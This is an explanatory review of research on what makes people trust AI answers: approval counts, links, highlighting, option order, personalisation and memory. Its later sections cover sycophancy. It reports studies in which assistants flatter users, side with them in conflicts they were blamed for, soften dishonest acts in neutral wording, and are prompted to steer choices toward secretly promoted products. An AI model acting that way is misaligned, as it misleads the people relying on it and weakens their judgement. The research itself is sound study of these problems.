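Li and Aral write in their abstract that positive feedback increases trust and negative feedback reduces it, but their published tables support a narrower claim. One table compares low approval counts with high ones. Another compares everyone shown an approval count, high or low, with people who saw the AI answer alone. The difference in trust between those two groups was only 0.018 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither table compares high counts with no count.

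We can still make a rough estimate by assuming that half the counts were low. The group's average of +0.018 would then lie midway between the effects of high and low counts, which are 0.213 points apart. Compared with no count, high counts would have an effect of about +0.12 points and low counts about -0.09. Both halves of the claim in the abstract may therefore be true, but the estimate depends on the assumed mix, and Li and Aral don't report a test of it.

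The design may also have exaggerated the response. A participant could see 12% beside one answer and 88% beside the next, which makes the second figure stand out. People might take less notice on a website that puts a high count beside every answer.

### Links, highlighting and explanations

Li and Aral compared each other group with people who saw only the AI answer. The differences are in points on the seven-point scale.

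| What participants saw | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| Coloured highlighting | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Explanation of AI search | −0.011 (not significant) | +0.011 (not significant) |
| Presented as an ordinary search result | +0.043 (doubtful) | +0.141 |

Links raised trust even when one of them was broken or irrelevant. In answers where Li and Aral swapped in one bad link, trust fell by only 0.021 points, which could easily be chance. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer, but the study found no evidence that they noticed the bad ones. Because only one link in each of these answers was bad, a person who checked a different one would have found nothing wrong. Like the approval counts, the links seem to have raised trust mainly by being present, although a link also gives a careful reader something to check.

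The highlighting, by contrast, carried information. Green marked statements that had a valid source, and orange marked claims that conflicted with other evidence online. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange, and trust was 0.338 points lower for the orange-only answers. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether it shows high or low confidence, but no participant saw green alone. By the same rough arithmetic as for the approval counts, participants would have trusted answers with both colours about as much as answers with no highlighting, and the orange-only answers would account for nearly all of the drop in trust. Some of that drop may have been justified, because the claims marked orange did conflict with other evidence.

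The explanation of AI search's strengths and weaknesses had no overall effect. It did raise trust among people who had never used generative AI, even though it warned them that the system could misrepresent facts.

### Do people trust AI answers less?

Li and Aral also report that people trust AI search less than ordinary search on average, but the gap was only 0.043 points and failed a stricter check. When they randomly reassigned participants to groups 500 times on the computer, chance alone produced a gap that large about 27% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that users see an AI answer as especially objective. The gap in willingness to share passed the same check. The safest reading is that people trusted the same text about equally under either label, but were a little less willing to share it when they thought AI had written it.

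Surveys suggest a much wider gap. In a YouGov survey reported by Search Engine Journal, 28% of US online searchers said they trust information from an AI assistant, against 70% for a search engine. In a Pew Research Center survey, roughly half of the Americans who had come across AI summaries while searching trusted them at least somewhat, but only 6% trusted them a lot. The gap may be wider in surveys because a general question about AI reminds people of its well-known mistakes, while a fluent paragraph about vaccines gives them nothing specific to object to.

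People may also follow advice from a source they say they distrust. Zac and Gal gave 265 participants 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Those who shopped with an AI chatbot reported lower trust than those who used ordinary search, but spent more.

### The order of options in a chat

When an assistant recommends several things, the first may benefit from its position, as the first search result does. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this as part of an experiment in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a book to receive. The researchers secretly promoted a random fifth of the catalogue, so people choosing at random would take a promoted book 20% of the time.

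In an ordinary search interface that ranked the promoted books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. In a chat that showed them first in a row of recommendations, with neutral descriptions, 26.8% did. This was reliably above the 20% expected by chance, but not reliably higher than in the search interface. When the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the promoted books, the figure rose to 61.2%, about 41 points above chance.

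This result is only partly reassuring about order, because readers have their own tastes and can judge a novel from its description. Guan and Cutrell's results suggest that position matters more when people can't recognise the right answer, and Salvi and colleagues didn't test questions of that kind.

The order in which the assistant receives the options may also affect its own choice. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopping agent choosing between two products took the first one in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the other information gave it little reason to prefer either. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) reports a small effect for most models. On average, they recommended the fifth hotel in a list 3.7 percentage points less often than the first. For one older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, being first raised the recommendation rate by about 26 points.

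Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared five models' behaviour over 7,000 shopping sessions with data on human shoppers. Like people, the models were less likely to inspect listings further down, but the effect was smaller than in people. Position affected the models' final choices mainly when they were set to reason less, so stronger models that reason at length may be less affected. Any remaining effect is hard for users to spot. If an assistant tells a shopper that a 14-inch laptop is best, she doesn't see the list it came from and can't know that the laptop was at the top.

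### One answer instead of a list

An assistant often gives a single answer instead of a list. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) argue that this turns position bias into "presentation bias", in which the summary at the top of the page gains an authority that the sources below can no longer offset. They don't test this idea, but they do show that such summaries have become more common. Of the same 12,000 queries run in the United States each year, 42% produced an AI answer in 2024 and 67% in 2025.

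Aral and colleagues also cite a Pew analysis in which people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't. Fewer clicks don't prove greater belief, since a summary may be all someone needs. Google doesn't show summaries at random, so the two sets of searches probably differed in other ways too.

Randomised experiments are better evidence. Aral and colleagues describe two in which people searched either with a language model or in the conventional way. People who used the model took half as long and were about as accurate when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

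Single answers had a similar influence before ChatGPT existed. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, ran three experiments with 1,736 Americans, who read basic information about two candidates for prime minister of Australia. They then received "the answer" to a question, either in a box above the search results or from a voice assistant. Biased answers produced large shifts in opinions and voting preferences, and few people noticed the bias. The researchers chose an election on which most participants would be undecided, so the shifts would probably be smaller among people who already had a view.

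Shopping data give less support to the idea that a single answer has special authority. *Straight to the Product*, by Iannelli and Ai (2026) of the company Scrunch AI, linked people's conversations with assistants to their later browsing at twenty large retailers. After an answer that named a specific product, 2.07% of users visited that product's page within a day, compared with 0.02% in the same people's earlier weeks. Whether the answer named one product or several made no detectable difference. However, the study measured visits rather than purchases, and the questions that lead assistants to name one product may differ from those that lead them to name several.

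People do not always accept what a chatbot offers. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), participants used a chatbot, a set of filters or both to find a live event to attend. Those with only the chatbot searched for longer. They also valued their chosen event less than people with both tools did, and were less satisfied with it than people with only the filters. Most people can tell whether a concert appeals to them, so they can reject a weak recommendation more easily than they can reject a wrong dose of medicine.

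None of these experiments showed approval counts beside chat replies or changed the order of competing factual claims within a chat. The closest evidence for both comes from search pages, and it may not transfer well. A chat user can ask why an option came first, which a student looking at Google results couldn't do. But that student could see nine other links, while a chat user may see no alternative unless she asks for one. To measure the effect directly, researchers would need to randomly vary the order or the count in an assistant's replies to factual questions and compare people's judgements before and after.

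## What does personalisation change in an answer, and does it raise trust?

Popularity mostly shapes an answer before anyone asks the question, through training data, raters' choices or somebody's ranking. Personal details usually come in when the user asks. They don't alter the model itself. They alter its context, which is all the text the model receives before it writes a reply, including the question. Without personal details, the chance of any particular answer is

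P(answer | question)

With them, it becomes

P(answer | question, personal details)

If a user's details include video editing, the AI is more likely to recommend a laptop with a better screen, whether or not it explains why.

### How personal details reach the model

The simplest case is custom instructions, which the user types on a settings page and the assistant takes into account in later conversations. In the version of ChatGPT that Wang, Ho and Koyejo describe in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), the page has fields for what the user does, what traits ChatGPT should have and what else it should know. Saved memories are short notes about the user that the assistant keeps from earlier conversations. Past chats can also enter the context more directly, as whole conversations or as passages that a search program picks out because they resemble the new question.

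Outside researchers can't check exactly how a commercial assistant's memory feature personalises answers, because the programming interface they use doesn't include it. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) built their own version for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. A language model read each person's chat history in chunks of 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and kept updating a profile of that person. The researchers then added the profile to the context, with an instruction to personalise the reply.

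The notes that ChatGPT saves are easier to study, since users can request a copy of their data. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memories donated by 80 users. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without a detected request from the user. The researchers detected requests by searching for set phrases such as "remember" or "note that", which will miss some requests that people word differently.

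About half of the memories (52%) contained psychological information, such as a user's fears, beliefs or goals. One was a fear of failure when making major career decisions. If ChatGPT had stored this about the woman who asks whether to leave her job, its reply might lean towards caution, and she might not know why. Most memories (84%) came directly from what the user had said. The rest had a weaker basis, so a personalised answer may depend on something the user never told the assistant.

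### What users think memory does

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27 for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, using ChatGPT's memory as the main example. The users' explanations of this memory fell into four groups.

Some participants believed that memory lasted only for one conversation. They may open a new chat to make the assistant forget a bad instruction, which won't work if it has saved the instruction as a memory. Others thought that their chats went into the model's training data. That can happen, but training is separate from memory and doesn't give the assistant a private file on them. A third group said the assistant summarised conversations and kept the important points, which is close to what Dash and colleagues observed. A fourth group said they didn't understand how memory worked. One participant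 who worked in AI research had never used the feature.

The interviews included too few people to show how common each belief is. But a person who thinks every chat starts with no memory of earlier ones has little reason to suspect that today's recommendation depends on something she said last month. Unless the assistant labels the answer as tailored, she'll probably read it as advice that would suit anyone.

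### Framing, recommendation and fact

Personal details can change an answer in three ways, and only one of them necessarily affects whether a factual statement is true.

Personalisation can change how an answer is framed. If the assistant has a record that a user edits video, it might compare the daily limit for acetaminophen to a storage card with limited space for footage. The comparison may help or annoy her, but the limit is still 4,000 milligrams. Personalisation can also change the recommendation, so that the assistant recommends a 16-inch laptop to her and a 14-inch one to her neighbour. Such differences are often the purpose of personalisation, and both recommendations can be good.

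An AI needs a good reason to change a factual claim for a particular user. Liver disease could justify giving a different maximum dose for a drug, but a user's past remark that drug labels are too cautious wouldn't justify giving a higher one.

Changing an answer's framing can also change its content, because a short answer has room for only some of the facts. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. Each of the 38 participants compared explanations written with and without their own chat history in the context. On average, the history made no reliable difference. But when a model had inferred someone's politics very accurately, its explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to that person's views, on a four-point scale, than when it had inferred nothing. A reader with other politics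 would then get a different policy, even though every sentence in the explanation could be true.

### The same questions from 800 accounts

To see how much answers vary in real use, Wang and colleagues had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same 13 questions into their own accounts. The researchers also sent the questions to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the programming interface, where the model has no information about the user.

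For all nine questions that asked for recommendations, the answers varied more between users' accounts than between repeated runs through the interface. When asked which companies the user might like, the interface runs named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in users' accounts. So a person who sees Tesla on her list can't assume that everyone else does. The study doesn't show whether her list suited her better than the standard one.

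Two other questions, one about mutations in a piece of mouse DNA and one about blood pressure in the neck and the knee, came from a medical section of a standard knowledge test. A user's history should not affect either answer, but for one of the questions, the answers given to different accounts included all four multiple-choice options. Wang and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so answers to most factual questions would presumably vary less.

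This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personal data. A chat website may add its own instructions and settings, which would change the answers even for a new user. Participants also copied the text by hand. Four of the 32 original conversations with usable links contained earlier messages, although participants were supposed to start a new chat for each question.

A second test came closer to isolating the effect of personalisation. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini 514 knowledge questions through the interface, adding either a stranger's chat history or an invented user profile. Gemini scored lower with these additions than in any of its runs without them. GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer that hadn't appeared in ten ordinary runs on 23% of the questions when a chat history was added, and on 13% when a profile was added. Ten more ordinary runs would probably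 have produced some new answers too, so the added text probably doesn't account for all of these. Both models are well behind today's, which may answer more consistently.

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found less cause for concern on factual questions. They gave nine models 999 multiple-choice questions in law and philosophy. In each, the user claimed to believe strongly in a wrong answer. Half the time, the context also included an invented persona with details such as age, education and personality.

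The user's stated belief lowered accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points in philosophy and 15 in law. With a persona added, the losses were 15 and 16 points. In philosophy, eight of the nine models agreed with the wrong answer about as often with a persona as without one. In law, the only significant change Kelley and Riedl report is that the persona reduced how often Mistral Small 3.2 agreed with the wrong answer, from 68% to 57%.

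But the personas were random and unrelated to the questions, whereas a saved note that the user distrusts drug labels is relevant to the dose. The experiment also didn't test personas without a stated belief, so it can't show whether personal details alone would change a factual answer.

### Does knowing the user make a model more agreeable?

Jain and colleagues found much larger effects when they asked for personal advice. Their 38 participants, all students at US colleges, each sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. In each conflict, the forum's readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each prompt ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?"

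Another model, GPT-4o, labelled a reply as sycophantic only if the reply didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong. In a sample of 300 replies, its labels matched the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time. The table gives the sycophancy rate without any context and the estimated change, in percentage points, when the context included a participant's chat history or memory profile.

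| Model | No context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro cleared the user of blame in roughly seven or eight replies out of ten, up from about three without one. The researchers created the profiles themselves, so this result doesn't measure the memory feature in Google's Gemini app. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change with either kind of context.

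The profile's content may not have been the main cause. In three models, the profile had a far larger effect than the full chat history, even though it is a shortened version of that history and can't contain more information about the user. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, explains the larger effect. In the two models where they could test it, how well the model understood someone's personality also made no significant difference. Conversations with no personal details raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout, so part of the effect apparently comes from the longer context.

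Kelley and Riedl used posts from the same forum and got a different result. They compared pairs of replies, one written with a persona in the context and one without. The reply with the persona was more emotionally validating in 64% of pairs and used softer, less directive language in 68%. But the persona had no consistent effect on how much responsibility the replies put on the user. The reply with the persona put more on the user in 50% of pairs, the rate expected by chance.

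Two differences between the studies could explain this. Kelley and Riedl gave no instruction about how to use the persona, while Jain and colleagues told the models to personalise, and the studies tested different models. If the instruction is responsible, a developer could keep the memory feature and still reduce the flattery by rewording the instruction.

On general advice questions, personas even made the models more willing to disagree. For instance, when asked how to avoid regretting big purchases, a model might point to the user's habits and suggest that the real problem lay elsewhere. The reply with the persona accepted the user's framing more readily than the reply without it in only 27% of pairs.

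Personalisation had the opposite effect in debates, and Kelley and Riedl conclude that its effect depends on whether the model is acting as an adviser or a peer. When a user agreed or disagreed with a model's argument, the reply with a persona sounded more open and less confident in 70% of pairs. Because a model can sound open while keeping its position, they also ran ten-round debates in which one copy of Qwen3 235B tried to change another copy's mind. Giving the defender a persona for its opponent didn't make it give in significantly more often, but it did give in more often when the opponent argued from vivid personal experience. A moving story can persuade someone who knows nothing else about the speaker, so this finding is at least partly about the kind of argument.

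### Does tailoring make an assistant more convincing?

These studies measured models' replies, which may not affect people as expected. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested a change in framing alone on 407 people in the United Kingdom.

Participants read about Harborview, an invented city planning a flood barrier system. Experts recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. After talking to a GPT-5.4-based assistant that argued the experts were exaggerating the risks, they answered both questions again.

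The assistant used the same counterarguments with every participant. For half of them, it also tailored the counterarguments: it said it would explain the point through the person's job, studies or hobbies, then used analogies from that field. Separately, half the participants got a warm assistant that used greetings, praise and emojis, and the other half got a neutral one. The last column shows how strongly participants agreed, on a seven-point scale, with statements that the assistant was honest and unbiased and had integrity.

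| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts | Approved at first, then rejected | Trust in the assistant's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.8 points | 60.3% | 5.09 |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.2 points | 54.2% | 4.80 |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 57.5% | 4.87 |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56.4% | 4.79 |

The plain assistant weakened confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring a neutral assistant's replies reduced this effect by 7.6 points. Tailoring a warm assistant's replies seemed to increase it, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Averaged over both tones, tailoring made a difference of only 1.7 points, also indistinguishable from zero. These results don't establish that tailoring makes an assistant less persuasive in general, but they do suggest that it gave no advantage over the plain version.

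Trust and decisions also didn't differ reliably between the four groups. Of the people who first approved the budget, 54% to 60% in each group rejected it after talking to the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who first rejected it moved the other way. There was no group without an assistant, so some people might have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. Still, the large difference between the two directions suggests the assistants' arguments had an effect.

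The scenario had no correct answer, so these switches don't count as over-reliance, but they show how much influence an assistant can have without any information about the user. They also show that lower trust doesn't always mean less reliance. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's honesty less but were more likely to end up rejecting the budget.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that the references to people's backgrounds may have looked like a sales technique or diluted the arguments with irrelevant material. The tailored replies were about 21 words longer, but the extra words added no new information about flood barriers. Neither explanation has been tested. Participants also had no personal stake in the answer, because the budget was made up.

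### When every conversation is personalised

Other experiments suggest that personalised replies can change minds for the better. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that personalised conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But as Yazan and colleagues point out, every conversation meant to change a belief was personalised. The experiment therefore can't show whether these conversations worked better than the same evidence in a standard form would have.

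Lin and colleagues' 2025 research on political persuasion shows how much a comparison with unpersonalised replies can matter. According to Yazan and colleagues, everyone in the first three experiments received replies tailored to their stated political preferences, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. The fourth experiment added a group that received unpersonalised replies, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

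A much larger 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, with about 77,000 participants, also found little benefit from personalisation, which mattered less than the model's size, its training or the style of argument. However, in a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's personalities or political outlook were more persuasive than unmatched ones. Such matching can change which arguments a person reads, whereas the Harborview assistant used the same arguments and changed only the analogies.

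### Five days with a personalised adviser

A single conversation may be too short for personalisation to build trust. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) followed 992 people who talked to an assistant about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the assistant. One kept no information between sessions, another received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, and the third received a description of the person based on a long questionnaire about their life, personality and interests.

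Participants rated both personalised versions as clearly more personal. But they didn't rate them as more competent or useful, or their replies as more appropriate, and they felt no closer to them. Ratings of competence rose by about 0.14 points per session in all three groups, as did ratings of usefulness.

The experiment didn't randomise exposure, and everyone in the analysis completed all five sessions. The topic changed each day and about 10% of those who started dropped out, so some of the rise could come from the order of the topics or the loss of less satisfied people. Neither problem affects the comparison between the three versions much, because similar shares dropped out of each.

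On the first day, people with a personalised version were less inclined to take its advice than people without one, by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 in the questionnaire group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant can feel intrusive if it seems to know too much too soon, but this can't fully explain the result because the memory group's assistant had no memories on day one. Both personalised versions did have instructions on how to personalise, and the researchers acknowledge that these may have caused the difference. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, and fastest in the questionnaire group, whose gap had roughly halved by the fifth day.

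In a final task about unusual uses for a household object, the assistant offered participants both plausible and impossible ideas. Neither personalised group accepted more of the impossible ideas than the group without personalisation, but the memory group accepted about 0.5 more of the plausible ones on average (p = 0.027). This result was exploratory and wasn't corrected for the study's many other comparisons, so it could easily be chance. In any case, accepting a plausible idea isn't a mistake.

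An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues describe, fits this pattern. Giving an assistant access to past chats didn't make it more likeable or engaging, but people became more inclined to see it as a friend than as a tool. If seeing it as a friend makes them more willing to act on what it says, a questionnaire about the assistant's competence might not detect that effect.

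### Why surveys give a different answer

Surveys tend to find that personalisation and trust are correlated. Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, 2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who used language models for emotional support. Those who found the assistant more personalised also trusted it more, even in a statistical model that included privacy, bias and how human the assistant seemed. Amat-Lefort and colleagues interpret this as evidence that personalisation increases trust.

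The questionnaire measured everything at one time, however, so trust could instead lead to more personalisation. A person who trusts an assistant will tell it about her divorce or her debts, giving it more to personalise with, and someone who distrusts it may turn memory off.

Experience with the assistant could also produce both personalisation and trust. In the five-day trial, a person in the memory group typically rated the assistant's competence about 0.56 points higher on day five than on day one, and by then it had four days of memories about her. A survey that mixed first-day and fifth-day users of this version would find higher ratings among people whose assistant remembered more about them. Yet ratings rose just as fast in the group whose assistant remembered nothing. Yazan and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more often trusted their assistant more, regardless of which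 version they had.

Surveys also measure how personalised an assistant *seems*, which may partly reflect how good its answers are, because a clear, relevant reply can feel written for you. In the Harborview experiment, people whose assistant knew nothing about them were asked whether it had used their background. Their average rating was 3.9 out of 7, where 4 is neutral, but the ratings varied widely, so quite a few of these people must have believed that it had.

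The experiments are also weak because their personalisation was limited. A summary of four conversations, or an analogy from someone's hobby, is much less personal than a year of chats about health, money and family. The Harborview trial also held the arguments constant, so personalisation could not earn trust in the most obvious way, by improving the advice. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Qin and colleagues in which personalised health advice from AI did increase trust. That increase may be justified where a patient's details affect which treatment is safe.

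Such trust could still spread to answers where it isn't justified. If the assistant remembers that the woman edits video and finds her an excellent laptop, she has good reason to rely on its next laptop recommendation. She may also become more willing to believe the dose it gives her, although knowing that she edits video doesn't make the dose more accurate. None of these trials tested whether trust carries over in this way.

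## Why can an answer that agrees with the user seem objective?

Training can reward an AI assistant for agreeing with users, and its memory of a user sometimes makes it agree more. People often don't discount a reply that takes their side the way they would discount a loyal friend's opinion. One user told The New York Times in 2023 that a chatbot's replies rested on "analysis and data, not human emotions", according to The Star's *Seeking a sounding board* (2026).

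Suppose the woman who is thinking of leaving her job walked out of a meeting when her manager criticised her work. She asks an assistant whether she was wrong, and it replies that stepping away from an unproductive exchange is a recognised way to stop a conflict from getting worse. She may conclude that a neutral party has looked at the facts and decided she was right. There are at least three possible reasons for this.

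A user may take agreement as a sign of fairness. Most people think they see their own quarrels more or less accurately, so they expect a fair judge to agree with them and suspect bias in one who doesn't. If users judge AI assistants the same way, an assistant that agrees with them should seem unbiased and one that disagrees should seem biased, even when both are equally one-sided. The same should be true of human advisers.

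Impersonal wording may also keep users from noticing that an answer takes their side. "A recognised way to stop a conflict from getting worse", for example, sounds like a line from a management textbook. If wording has this effect, people would be more suspicious of the same agreement when it comes with compliments.

Or she may assume that a machine has no stake in the dispute. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls this the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people infer that a machine must be accurate and impartial because it has no feelings or interests. If this is what happens, the same words should be more persuasive from an AI than from a person, at least to people who think of machines this way, and a warning that the machine is biased should weaken its influence.

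These explanations are compatible, and one reply could benefit from all of them.

### How often assistants take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often assistants side with users and how that affects people. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, all of which are now well behind the best available.

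The researchers gave the models 11,587 prompts of three kinds. There were 3,027 requests for personal advice, which people had also answered. Another 2,000 were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask if they were in the wrong, and in every case the community had said yes. The other 6,560 were statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a piece of work. For each kind, the researchers calculated:

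endorsement rate = replies that endorse the user's action / (replies that endorse it + replies that reject it)

| Prompts | Human endorsement rate | Models' average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 39% | about 87% |
| Conflicts where the community blamed the user | 0% | 51% |
| Harmful or dishonest acts | no comparison | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues write that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. Stanford's own account, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, applies that figure to the advice requests and the Reddit posts together. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero, and a percentage increase over zero can't be calculated, so the 49% must be a gap in percentage points. The 87% in the table comes from reading the 48% gap for personal advice as percentage points too.

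The 87% is calculated only from replies that explicitly took a side. For a typical model, that was about 885 of the 3,027 advice replies, so the figure doesn't mean that models approved of nearly everything.

The community had blamed the user in every post, so a model that chose at random whether to blame the user would have disagreed with it 50% of the time. The 51% figure shows that models often disagreed with the community, but not whether the cause was flattery or poor judgement.

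Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 conflicts, each told once from each person's side. With no special instructions, the model told both people they weren't at fault in about 25% of the pairs. Some of those answers may have been right, since sometimes neither person is to blame. But when the researchers instructed the model to put agreement and validation first, the figure rose to 63% for the same conflicts.

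How much agreement is too much also depends on what the user wants from the assistant. Cheng and colleagues make this point in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter about their study. People use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion, and each role calls for a different amount of correction. A reply that takes the user's side may be enough for someone who wants comfort after a bad day, but someone who wants to know if she was wrong needs a neutral opinion.

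### An endorsement in neutral words

The models rarely told users outright that they were right. In Stanford's example, a user had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend to be unemployed, and asked if this was wrong. The model's reply began "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire", which it described as a desire to understand the relationship apart from money.

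The sentence contains no praise or explicit verdict, so a reader could easily mistake it for detached analysis. It uses "unconventional" instead of "dishonest" and gives a flattering guess about the user's motive rather than a judgement on the act. The reply also describes the deception without mentioning what it might have meant for the girlfriend.

In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, the agreeing assistant mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the disagreeing assistant did. A reply that discusses only the user's reasons can seem careful even though it leaves out the other person's side of the dispute.

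### What agreement did to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. The community had blamed the person in each conflict, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong.

One of these experiments also varied the tone of the replies, which was either warm and casual or neutral. The other varied whether participants were told that a person or an AI had written the reply, although an AI had written all of them.

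In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows how many points higher or lower people rated themselves on a seven-point scale after the model agreed with them than after it disagreed.

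| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, label varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair meant being ready to apologise, try to improve the situation or change one's own behaviour. The letters people wrote to the other person showed the same pattern, with 75% of those who had received answers that disagreed with them apologising or admitting fault, compared with 50% of those who had received answers that agreed.

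In the live chat, people also rated the abilities of the assistant that agreed with them 8% more trustworthy and its integrity 9% more trustworthy, and they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

The effects were smaller when people discussed conflicts from their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm views about who was to blame. Nobody independent had judged who was right in those conflicts. Some participants may have had good reason to feel justified, so their greater conviction isn't necessarily a mistake. The imagined conflicts do have a standard for comparison, although it is the opinion of a Reddit community.

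The experiments also had no neutral assistant. The gaps in the table therefore combine the effect of an assistant that sides with the user and the effect of one that condemns them, and the latter effect might account for much of the gaps. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval. This suggests that an assistant may need to object openly to avoid seeming to endorse what the user did.

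### Did people find both assistants equally objective?

According to Stanford, participants were equally likely to report that the agreeing and disagreeing assistants were objective, which suggests they couldn't tell when an assistant was flattering them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because it didn't come from ratings.

The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title as the *Science* paper, explains the method. Participants wrote freely about their impression of the assistant, and GPT-4o picked out the comments that described it as objective, fair or unbiased. These made up 7% of the comments on the agreeing assistant and 8% of those on the disagreeing one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

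Some people described a flattering assistant as objective, and one praised its "helpful guidance free from bias". But more than nine in ten comments didn't address its objectivity. Their writers may have found the assistant fair or biased, or may not have thought about it.

The *Science* paper reports a stronger result from its experiment with human and AI labels, in which participants did rate how objective the adviser seemed. Agreement had a larger effect on those who found the adviser more objective, making them more certain they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. Even here, the direction of cause is uncertain, since people may call a reply objective because it has convinced them.

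DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, avoided this problem by changing how neutral the assistant seemed. In their experiment, 2,144 Americans who held a misconception about economic policy discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds. ChatGPT was less successful at changing the minds of participants who had first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party.

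Appearing neutral therefore adds to an assistant's influence. In this case the assistant was correcting misconceptions, so the warning made people less likely to accept a correction they needed.

### When disagreement looks like bias

People may take agreement as a sign of fairness. The clearest support comes from three experiments by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots about political issues. Participants saw the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased.

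Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes one of the experiments, in which 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to validate the person's view in one group and to question it and open the person up to other perspectives in another, and gave it no instructions in a third. A fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs. This let the researchers compare the other groups' shifts in opinion with the shift among people who hadn't discussed politics, which Cheng and colleagues' experiments didn't allow.

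Chatbots that agreed with people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. A further experiment with 1,019 people used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Agreeing chatbots also made people more likely to consider themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

Both chatbots had instructions to lean either towards the user's view or away from it. The one that introduced other perspectives had, if anything, the more even-handed task, yet people saw it as the biased one. We would expect this if people treat their own view as neutral.

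Another possible explanation is that people think a chatbot has an agenda when it questions everything they say, whatever the subject. To rule this out, researchers could show the same text to supporters and opponents of gun control and see whether the two groups rated its bias differently.

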